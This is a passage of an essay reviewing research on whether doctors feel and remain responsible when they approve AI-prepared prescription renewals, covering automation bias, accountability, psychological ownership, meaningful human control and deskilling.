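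Three years earlier, a group that included some of the original team had given the task to 25 people in a brain scanner and found that orders made no difference to their binding on average (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*). Yet the volunteers' ratings of how responsible they felt fell by almost two thirds when they acted under orders. They may have been judging their position fairly, since people who act under orders often do deserve less of the blame. The lower ratings shouldn't be treated simply as an illusion or an excuse.

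When someone obeys an order, the sense of agency they lose does not necessarily pass to the person who gave it. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, added a "commander" to the task and found signs that commanders also felt less agency when they had someone else deliver the shock. Hospitals have many similar arrangements. For example, the committee that wrote the insulin protocol never sees the patient, and the nurse who gives the dose did not choose it, so perhaps nobody feels much like the author of the decision.

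Medical software seldom gives orders, and a doctor can nearly always refuse what it proposes, so a closer comparison is with people who are free to choose but have few options. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, gave participants seven buttons to choose from, three, or only one. Binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency, was strongest with seven buttons and weakest with one. A screen that offers a finished renewal and an "approve" button is close to the one-button condition, although the doctor can always choose not to press it.

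### Handing over the steps before the button

The experiment most similar to approving a renewal used a flight simulator. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them an expert at controlling aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared on their route, software detected the conflict. The researchers varied who or what then chose a new heading, set it on the autopilot and engaged it.

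| What the participant did | What the software did | A comparable lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the heading, set it and engaged it | Detected the conflict | Software reports that the renewal is due. The doctor chooses the drug, writes the order and sends it. |
| Set the heading and engaged it | Detected the conflict and chose the heading | Software recommends lisinopril. The doctor writes the order and sends it. |
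| Pressed the button to engage the heading | Detected the conflict, chose the heading and set it | Software prepares the whole order. The doctor approves it. |
| Watched | Did everything | Software sends the order itself. |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated how long the message reporting its success or failure had taken to appear. After nine manoeuvres at one level of automation, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused them. As the software took over each additional step, the delays seemed longer and the ratings fell. The two measures were closely correlated within each person.

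The first three conditions all ended with the same button press and differed only in what participants did before it. Berberian and colleagues inferred that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of controlling its result, as does the movement that triggers it. If they are right, requiring a clinician to press the last button preserves very little of that sense of control.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Only thirteen people took part, and each made only nine manoeuvres at each level. The estimates did not differ reliably at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. They may also have differed at longer delays simply because time drags for people who have less to do. In the ratings, people who had done less accurately said that they had caused less. Berberian and colleagues left it to later research to find out whether people who feel less in control also fly worse.

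### Control, knowledge and investment

The sense of agency attaches to single actions and their effects, but a doctor's relation to a decision usually lasts longer. She may think of a patient's treatment as hers for months. In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks reviewed a century of research on how people come to feel that things are theirs, including immaterial things such as ideas and pieces of work. They attributed the feeling to a wish to be effective, a need to define oneself and a need for a place of one's own. People develop it by controlling the thing, getting to know it closely and investing themselves in it.

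Control over a clinical decision means being able to change it and sometimes doing so. A doctor reviewing a lisinopril renewal has full formal control, because she can reject it, shorten it or prescribe something else. But if she has approved the last 300 renewals without altering one, she may no longer feel in control. A nurse following an insulin protocol has less authority, but if she regularly holds back a dose because a patient hasn't eaten, she probably feels more control over what he receives.

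Close knowledge is mostly knowledge of the patient. A family doctor who has treated a man for ten years knows that he sings in a choir and that he didn't complain when his last tablets made him dizzy. A locum who covers her surgery for a week has the same authority to approve or reject the man's prescription renewal, but knows him only as a name and some blood pressure readings. A summary can supply many of the facts that bear on the decision, but it may not make a doctor feel that she knows the patient.

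Doctors invest themselves in a decision when they search the record, call the patient, worry about the answer and write down their reasons. Most of this takes time, which a ready-made recommendation is meant to save. Investment can also create a feeling of ownership in someone who lacks the authority to decide. A junior doctor who sat up half the night with her patient may feel that he is hers, which is one reason the consultant's order to discharge him is hard to accept.

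Researchers have tested these routes mainly on work that teams produce together. *Antecedents and Consequences of Collective Psychological Ownership* describes questionnaires for measuring control, knowledge and investment, validated on samples of 210 and 140 team workers. In a doctoral thesis on the same subject, Goncalves found that among individuals, a feeling of shared ownership helped explain how investment and close knowledge were linked to team outcomes, such as how effective members judged the team to be. That finding did not include control. If the same held for clinical decisions, giving a doctor the power to refuse would do less for her sense of ownership than giving her time with the patient's record. But questionnaires cannot easily show cause and effect, and writing a report as a team is very different from prescribing treatment.

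A stronger sense of ownership isn't always better for the patient. A doctor who has spent a week establishing a diagnosis may be slow to give it up when a new test suggests a different one, while a colleague new to the case may see the mistake at once. Patients need a doctor who cares enough about the decision to check it and is still willing to change it.

### What being held to account does to judgement

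A clinic can tell its doctors that they will have to explain a decision, though it can't simply instruct them to feel that the decision is theirs. Psychologists have run many experiments on the effects of this kind of accountability. In the introduction to a thesis on accountability in work with automation, Wilkins cites 1980s experiments by Philip Tetlock in which accountability reduced certain biases and led people to think in more complex ways.

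Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability helps only under fairly demanding conditions. People must know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, and they should not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask, and more concerned with how people reached the decision than with how things turned out.

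A practice can hold a doctor accountable for outcomes, by contacting her only when a prescription renewal has harmed somebody, or for process, by picking renewals at random, including ones that went well, and asking what she checked. When errors are rare, judging her by outcomes teaches her the wrong lesson, even though outcomes are what patients care about. If she approves forty renewals without reading them, usually nothing bad will happen and the practice will have no reason to ask about them. A practice that reviewed her process would find out the first time it asked what she had checked.

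A doctor who learns only after a complaint that she must justify a decision has a strong reason to look for arguments in its favour and little reason to reconsider it. If she knows that her employer wants doctors to follow the software, she can satisfy it by doing so. A hospital reveals this preference when it requires a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

### Accountability for checking a machine

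*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on how well people check a machine. Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computerised aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. In another six cases, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map, and students followed it in an average of 3.92 of them.

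The students followed the aid even though they thought it could be wrong. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. But the aid also introduced new mistakes, and a better average combined with new mistakes is the pattern to fear in a program that prepares prescriptions.

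Skitka and her colleagues also tried accountability as a remedy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported early tests in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, and in 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a fuller experiment with students. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. A clinic that measures only how quickly its doctors empty their inboxes cannot count on this benefit. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched images for enemies with an automated aid. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable.

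Professionals may react differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

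This is the best evidence in the group that felt responsibility matters to the people on board an aircraft, or to patients, but it is weaker than it looks. Mosier and colleagues found the pattern afterwards, in existing differences among pilots, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more without either causing the other. The failure of imposed accountability is easier to explain, because airline pilots can already lose their licences and a conversation with a researcher adds little to that. The same is true of doctors, so a new form reminding them that they are accountable would probably change nothing.

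### What to expect of a clinician who approves

If these findings carry over to medicine, the doctor who approves a finished renewal will probably know that she approved it but feel only weakly that she decided it, mostly because she didn't form a view first. Suppose the software instead showed her the blood pressure readings and the message about the cough and asked her to choose between renewing, switching and waiting a week. She would then have to form a view before acting, and the decision would probably feel more like hers even if she still renewed the lisinopril.

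The feeling might fade further if the treatment goes badly. *It's Not My Fault* reports weaker binding when a key press led to a loss of money, so people may feel that an action was less their own once they learn it turned out badly, as a doctor might when a patient complains. But binding is a doubtful guide here, since many doctors blame themselves for years over harm they could not have prevented.

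Such doctors are a reason to doubt the whole prediction. Volunteers in these experiments had met their "victim" an hour before or were steering a simulated aircraft, and they had no licence to lose. A family doctor could lose her licence, and she will see the same patients again. Her training may also have taught her to feel responsible for whatever goes out under her name. The experiments and interviews with clinicians who take advice from AI are a better test of that than the key-press experiments.

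The prediction about checking is better supported, because the experiments measured errors directly. A doctor is more likely to open the record if she knows in advance that a colleague will pick two of the day's forty renewals and ask what she read before approving them. The practice would spend perhaps ten minutes a day on this, and the doctor would spend much longer, since she would now have to read the records for all forty renewals.

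## Do people feel less responsible when AI advises them?

In the experiments with keys and flight simulators, people felt less like the author of a result when someone or something else had chosen it. Studies of people working with AI test more directly whether advice has the same effect. In one large experiment, people who had help from AI felt as much in control as those without it, but less attached to what they had produced. Nearly all clinicians say they remain responsible when they use AI, though some expect their sense of responsibility to weaken.

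A researcher who asks "Who is responsible for this prescription?" may get an answer about duty, feeling or blame. The doctor who renewed the lisinopril would probably say that she is, because she knows what her licensing board expects, but her answer would reveal little about whether the decision feels like hers. To find out, a researcher would have to ask her how the decision feels, or watch what she does without being required to, such as calling the patient. Her colleagues and patients may judge her more harshly or more kindly than she judges herself.

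### What people feel when AI has done part of the work

The experiment on control and attachment comes from outside medicine. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 online volunteers 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation on behalf of an aid organisation that wanted to bring food into a refugee camp. The camp's commander, a member of a local militia, wanted his own guards to run the distribution and his men to get rations. The facts were scattered over 15 documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Like some of a doctor's work, the task involves reading a messy record under time pressure and forming a view to defend in conversation.

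The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first had only the documents and a notepad. The second also had a chatbot with access to the documents. The third received a finished AI analysis, organized by a framework that professional negotiators use. The fourth started with the same framework empty, and AI filled it in as they asked questions. They could accept or reject its later changes.

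Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their "decision agency", meaning how much they had controlled the process and could use, revise or ignore what they were offered. They also rated their psychological ownership, meaning how much the preparation felt like their own work and reflected their own reasoning, and how responsible they felt for its content.

Decision agency was almost identical in the four groups, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12, but people who had AI scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on ownership than people who worked without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would report more ownership than a random person from the other groups about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect is moderate, and many people who used AI still felt that the work was theirs.

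People in this experiment kept their sense of control but lost some of their sense of ownership. The common assurance that a doctor can always say no to medical AI addresses only control. The fourth group had the most say over how the analysis developed because they chose the questions, but AI wrote most of the answers, and they felt no more ownership than people who received a finished analysis. By analogy, letting a doctor choose which parts of the record the software summarises may do little to make the renewal feel like hers. She may need to do some of the reasoning herself. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could supply a structure and leave people to write the content, but they did not test this.

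The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about responsibility. Only one of the three ownership questions mentioned responsibility, and the result combines all three, so people may have felt just as responsible for work that felt less like their own. Nearly half of the participants had never negotiated, and none had to face the commander. More than 1,700 people started the study, and the share who finished ranged from 45% to 55% across groups. Those who finished had similar recorded characteristics, but those who quit may have felt differently about the work.

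*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey, offers some explanations for the loss of ownership. Its 52 respondents described two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that didn't. They tended to feel that work wasn't theirs when they had only approved what AI produced. One wrote, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Work still felt like their own when they had led it, rewritten it or thrown out a bad draft. Understanding the work also mattered. One respondent who could not follow the code AI had written expected to be annoyed at having to repair it, "since I don't even feel responsible for it".

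Needing AI's help did not seem to weaken people's sense of ownership. For the task that felt like their own, only 42% of respondents were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task that did not. Some felt strongly attached to illustrated books they could never have drawn. Similarly, a family doctor might feel that a rare diagnosis is hers even if she would not have thought of it alone, provided she led the search and understood the answer.

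Wei and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media, mostly reaching educated, heavy users of AI, and they present the survey as exploratory. It has no comparison with work done without AI, so it is hard to tell whether using AI made people feel less ownership of a task. The tasks they didn't feel were their own were often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which they had not wanted to do in the first place. Prescription renewals are a similar chore. A doctor may feel little ownership of them whoever prepares them, and perhaps felt just as little when a receptionist left her a pile of paper prescriptions to sign.

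Medical AI can also intrude on a conversation. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 people with interviewing experience conducted simulated interviews with and without AI prompts about what to ask next. They used AI as a support but resisted it as an assessor or competitor, and tensions arose over ownership. A doctor who sees suggested questions on her screen while a patient is talking might well feel the same.

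### How others judge someone who took advice

None of this shows that AI weakens ownership more than a human helper would. The negotiation experiment had no group that received its analysis from a colleague, and doctors who follow a dermatologist's advice may also feel that the decision is only partly their own. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment on ethical decisions in which people felt the same level of shared responsibility whether their adviser was a human or AI.

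One experiment examined how people assign responsibility and punishment to others. A decision-maker could keep 100 points, later exchanged for money, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some decision-makers first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that urged them towards one option. A representative sample of 633 Americans then considered every combination of advice and choice. For each, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, and each point spent took three points from the decision-maker. They also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 put all of it on the decision-maker and 50 split it equally.

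| Advice given to someone who then chose selfishly | Average points spent on punishment | Average responsibility score (higher means more on the adviser) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | No adviser |
| A person advised the selfish option | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| AI advised the selfish option | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| A person advised the generous option | 6.21 | 15.9 |
| AI advised the generous option | 6.03 | 16.6 |

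Evaluators were more lenient towards people who had followed bad advice and harsher towards people who had ignored good advice. Whether the advice came from a person or AI made no detectable difference to the punishment. Evaluators did assign about two points more responsibility to people who had followed AI than to people who had followed a human. This gap is small compared with the 22-point difference between people who had followed a human's selfish advice and people who had rejected a human's generous advice, and Leib and colleagues treat the measure as exploratory. Evaluators could also assign more responsibility to one party only by assigning less to the other, although people often hold two parties fully responsible for the same thing.

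People may expect AI advice to give them little protection from blame. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others, in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advice to an algorithm's. A doctor with the same preference would ask a colleague about difficult cases and use AI for easy ones, where she is least likely to check the answer.

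These results apply only loosely to medicine. Anyone can see that keeping all the money is selfish, but most people couldn't tell whether a dry cough should have changed a prescription. They would have to judge whether the doctor was careful enough, and studies with mock jurors examine that judgment more directly.

### What clinicians say

For the German study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly on personal devices with free software. They used it to find diagnoses they might have missed, to look up drug doses and, often, to seek confirmation of a view they had already formed.

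Of the 17 trainees, eleven said that responsibility stays with the doctor and cannot pass to AI, and fourteen said that the decision remains the doctor's. The researchers recorded at least one of these statements for 16 of the trainees. Yet seven, including five of the eleven who said that responsibility stays with the doctor, worried that AI could make doctors feel less responsible or treat decisions as coming from outside themselves. One said, "It could be that you feel less responsible as a doctor".

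The five were describing a duty and predicting a feeling, so they were not contradicting themselves. Some trainees noticed that the feeling might not match the duty. They described AI as an outside perspective that made a decision feel easier but left their professional responsibility unchanged, and several thought this mismatch could mislead a doctor. One said that responsibility could be truly shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal liability for its product.

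Part of the relief may come from having someone or something to consult. One trainee said that a hospital doctor can call the senior physician, while a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask AI. Seven trainees thought that the breadth of general practice and the lack of colleagues nearby made family doctors more likely to accept AI's answers uncritically. Three acknowledged that AI had strongly influenced them, or nearly had, in one of their own cases.

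Specialists also place responsibility on the physician, and so do their patients. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. One patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Participants found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by physicians. The physicians' concerns included having to answer for software they could neither modify nor audit. A doctor in that position may accept responsibility for a mistake and still feel that it was not hers.

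For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about software meant to rule out disease of the heart's arteries. Respondents, cardiologists among them, said that such a system could shift responsibility and trust. Eight of the cardiologists liked the idea of using it to clarify or verify their own judgement. They were discussing a system they might use one day, however, and the interviews took place between September 2020 and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they are poor evidence of how doctors feel about AI now.

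In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) used a survey experiment to test whether the clinical situation changes what clinicians think. They gave each of 68 German clinicians one of three written cases, according to their date of birth. In the first, AI recommended an intensive care treatment that departed from the guidelines. In the second, an emergency team disagreed with AI and had little time to decide. In the third, a cancer doctor and patient considered an individual recommendation that no guideline covered. The clinicians' answers to three statements about responsibility averaged 4.33 on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between the cases.

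The score looks like firm agreement, but it is unclear what clinicians were agreeing with because their answers to the three statements were only weakly related. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well questions measure the same thing, was 0.35, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A clinician could score highly because she felt responsible for such decisions or because she wanted somebody to be clearly responsible for them. The study was also so small that it could reliably detect only fairly large differences between the cases, so it does not establish that time pressure, for example, has no effect on how responsible clinicians feel.

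Moldt and colleagues also surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians about whether AI threatened their professional identity, for instance by making their expertise less distinctive or undermining confidence in their skills. Students felt more threatened than clinicians, by about 0.7 standard deviations, although both groups expected much the same benefits from AI. Feeling threatened is different from feeling less responsible, but if doctors feel responsible for decisions partly because they see themselves as experts, AI may weaken that feeling more in students, who are still forming that view of themselves. Following the students into practice would be one way to find out.

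### How much weight the clinicians' answers can bear

Doctors have good reasons to tell an interviewer that they remain responsible. Their profession teaches it, patients want to hear it, and a doctor who denied it would be admitting to a professional failing. The interviewer in the German study was a trainee in general practice, and some participants already knew members of the research team. That may have made the conversation more open, but it also meant that participants were answering a peer. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially desirable answers, particularly about their use of AI. Some of the people Wei and colleagues surveyed were also reluctant to tell others that they had used AI.

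The same pressure could distort doctors' answers about how responsible they feel, in either direction. It is easier to say that "you" might feel less responsible than to say "I did", so a remark about doctors in general may come from personal experience. It may also be speculation repeated from a lecture on the dangers of AI. The published interviews don't show which is more common. It would be better for researchers to ask about a particular patient, soon after the decision and before the doctor knows the outcome.

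We can't tell from these numbers how common the worry is either. Seven out of 17 is 41%, but even with a random sample of 17 trainees, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers contacted 48 trainees and everyone who took part already used AI. The other ten didn't necessarily disagree. Interviewers often let people talk about what interests them, so some may not have raised the subject.

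Asking AI a question also differs from receiving its finished work. The German trainees mostly chose when to open a chatbot, and many had already formed an opinion, so they kept much of the control, knowledge and effort that make a decision feel like one's own. The doctor with forty prepared renewals has not asked for advice on any of them. If seven of 17 trainees worry about feeling less responsible even when they start the exchange themselves, it would be surprising if doctors felt more responsible for work that AI began without them. But interviews with the trainees cannot show how much less responsible those doctors feel.

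For now, it is reasonable to believe what clinicians say about their duty and to treat what they say about feeling responsible as informed guesses. These guesses are more credible because they agree with the results of the negotiation experiment and the simulated flights. However, neither the interviews nor the written cases compared how clinicians felt about real decisions made with and without AI.

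### Whether a weaker feeling harms patients

Feeling less responsible is a worry mainly because a doctor might then check less, which the study of airline pilots suggested but could not prove. Less ownership can, however, accompany better work. In the negotiation experiment, people who used AI covered 3.65 percentage points more of what the expert negotiators thought a good preparation should contain, even though the preparation felt less like their own.

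However, people with AI were no better at spotting the risks in the agreements they proposed. Only 52 of the 481 people who used the assistant ever asked it to check, defend or correct a claim. We can't tell from this whether they would have asked more often if the work had felt more like theirs. The experiment was also a lenient test. A weak sense of responsibility is likely to do the most damage when the software is wrong, but the experiment did not plant errors in the AI's material to see who would catch them.

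The harm could also appear after most studies have stopped measuring. Ma and colleagues cite research by Vivienne Chi and others on goals that AI writes for people. The goals were better at first, but people felt less ownership of them, were less committed to them and followed through less. Similarly, a doctor might choose the right drug with AI's help but not think to ask two weeks later whether the cough had gone. A study that measured only whether the prescription was right would miss the lack of follow-up.

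On the other hand, feeling somewhat less responsible might do no harm, or might even help. The relief that the German trainees described could be good for a doctor who is alone with an uncertain case and would otherwise order needless tests to reassure herself. The trainees also warned that relief can turn into false security when AI agrees with a mistaken view, so its value depends on whether the doctor's confidence is justified.

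To test whether feeling responsible affects care, researchers would have to change that feeling without changing what doctors know about the patient. A practice could give two groups of doctors the same AI-prepared prescription renewals, a few with planted errors that a pharmacist would intercept. It would tell one group that each patient will receive a message naming the doctor who made the decision, and the other that the message will name only the practice. The researchers would ask the doctors how responsible they felt, and record whether they opened the patient's notes, how many errors they caught and whether they later followed up patients without being told to. Having doctors write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation might also make them feel more responsible, but it wouldn't isolate the feeling, because they would also have studied the record.

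If the first group felt more responsible but caught no more errors and followed up no more patients, that would count against the worry. If they did better, the cause might still be fear of a complaint rather than a feeling that the decision was theirs, so the researchers would need to ask about both. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught, each group would need about 385 faulty renewals. In practice it would need more, because each doctor would handle several and a careful doctor tends to be careful with all of them.

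## When does a clinician's approval amount to a decision?

A doctor who approves a renewal has made a decision only if what she knows about the patient could have changed the result. If she would have clicked "approve" with or without a message about a cough, she is still accountable for the renewal, but nobody has checked it, and the clinic's log looks the same either way. Prior review protects patients only to the extent that the clinician can notice a mistake and stop it.

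### What a real check requires

A reviewer needs the time to read whatever is relevant to the case and access to all of it, including anything the software left out, such as the message about the cough. She also needs the skill to judge what she reads. Any family doctor knows that lisinopril can cause a cough, but few could check an AI reading of a brain scan.

Even a skilled doctor with the whole record may not check much of it if she sees the software's answer before forming her own view, because she will tend to look for signs that the software is right. She must also be free to refuse without penalty. If rejecting a renewal means filling in a form, falling behind on a target or explaining herself to a manager, approving is easier whatever the record contains.

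Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, use the term "decision substitution" for cases where these conditions aren't met. They argue that a program sold as decision support is in effect making the decision if nobody could assess all the factors behind its recommendation in a reasonable clinical time. That test is too strict as it stands, because a doctor doesn't need to retrace everything the software did if she can check its conclusion against the patient. A radiologist, for example, can look at the spot the software marked and see the fracture.

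Their example of discharge planning shows how much that second kind of check can require. A program concludes from the record that a patient who can't walk on level ground may go home and have physiotherapy there. But his building has stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to his bedroom, which aren't in the record. A doctor could read the whole record and still approve the mistake unless she asked him where he lives.

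### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep meaningful control but few had defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory of Fischer and Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for what they do when they act from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Control over a machine, on their account, has two conditions:

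1. Tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must appreciate that others may hold her responsible for them.

A program that never uses patients' messages would renew the lisinopril whether or not the patient had a cough. The cough is a reason to reconsider the drug, so the program fails to track a reason that matters. A doctor who reads the messages can make up for this. But if she assumes that the program has already taken them into account, she misunderstands what it can do. Tracing then fails as well, unless somebody else in the clinic knows both what data the program uses and how the doctors rely on it.

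On this account, a clinician's approval isn't enough to establish meaningful human control, and it isn't always necessary. The doctor who clicks through forty renewals doesn't exercise that control by approving them. A program that renewed prescriptions on its own might be under meaningful human control if it stopped whenever a patient reported a new symptom, and if a named physician understood its limits and accepted responsibility for using it.

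The account doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. Janhonen and colleagues mention a lawsuit that accuses the insurer United Healthcare of using an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan. If the accusation is true, the algorithm may have tracked the insurer's reasons very well. For use in medicine, the condition needs to specify the patient's interests. The account also sets no threshold, so a clinic can't use it to determine whether 30 seconds per renewal is enough.

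### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, including when it is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested for it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

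Three graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with partly flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors with unaltered advice also got the first-choice diagnosis right more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

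In the group given flawed advice, only half the cases came with deliberately wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other half, doctors in this group were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with about 90% for doctors who had good advice on the same cases. So doctors given wrong advice often either caught the error or never looked at it.

Qazi and his colleagues attribute the whole gap to automation bias, but their trial can't support that because it had no group without AI. Doctors given flawed advice also lost the help that the others received, so they would have scored lower on those cases even if they had ignored every wrong suggestion. The trial shows that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice does, but not how much worse than no advice.

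Doctors are also poor judges of their own reliance on AI. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 crossover trial in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with the AI misleading them. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that it had misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a similar problem among 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. After using AI, 65 of them became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they had noticed its influence but couldn't tell whether it helped.

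*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested a remedy. The trial gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families produced the scores. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

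The lights sensibly direct a doctor's limited time to the cases that need it. But they work by adding more AI, and tests with planted errors may overstate how well they work. Other models can easily spot a mistake that a person inserts into ChatGPT's answer, because they probably would not have made it themselves. They may well share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, though, since developers train them on similar material, and in that case the light would be green despite the error.

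### Whether reviewers lose the skill to review

Using AI may weaken the skills clinicians need to check it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse when a machine does the work, and the best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date.

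The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The six-point fall is large compared with the gain from AI itself, which Budzyń and colleagues put at 8.1 points based on 20 randomised trials.

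Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in the critical appraisal *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients differed between the two periods. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detection, but other differences may remain. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether chance alone determined who had an examination without AI in the later period. It also doesn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Detection was low in both periods compared with the US target of 35%.

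The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, but by very different amounts. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. The comparison covers only two periods, so other changes over those months, such as in staffing or workload, could have contributed to the fall.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, since three months seems a short time to lose a skill after decades of practice. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled less across the screen when software marked the growths for them. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker might search less actively when the software is off. That would be easier to reverse than lost skill. To find out whether AI caused the fall, a trial could randomly assign doctors, rather than patients,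 to months with or without AI and then test them all without it.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, and searching a bowel is different work from approving prescriptions. In prescribing, the worry that AI weakens doctors' skills applies most naturally to young doctors. A family doctor who has weighed up thousands of renewals can recognise a bad one at a glance, but someone who has only approved renewals prepared by AI may never learn to.

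### One thousand renewals

Suppose, for illustration, that AI prepares 1,000 renewals and gets 20 wrong. A doctor who catches 60% of the errors stops 12 and misses 8. If she spends 30 seconds on each renewal, the review takes about 8 hours. If she spends five minutes on each, enough to open the record and read the recent messages, it takes about 83 hours. If the slower review raised her catch rate to 90%, she would stop six more errors in 75 more hours of work, or one per 12.5 hours. A doctor with forty renewals a day would spend 20 minutes a day on the faster review or 3 hours 20 minutes on the slower one.

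The sums change as the software improves.

| Wrong renewals in 1,000 | Caught (60%) | Missed | Review time per error caught, at 30 seconds a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | about 7 hours |

At forty renewals a day, the doctor would encounter an error almost daily with the worst of these programs and about once every two and a half working weeks with the best. Her catch rate would probably fall below 60%, because people search less carefully when they rarely find anything. The American psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

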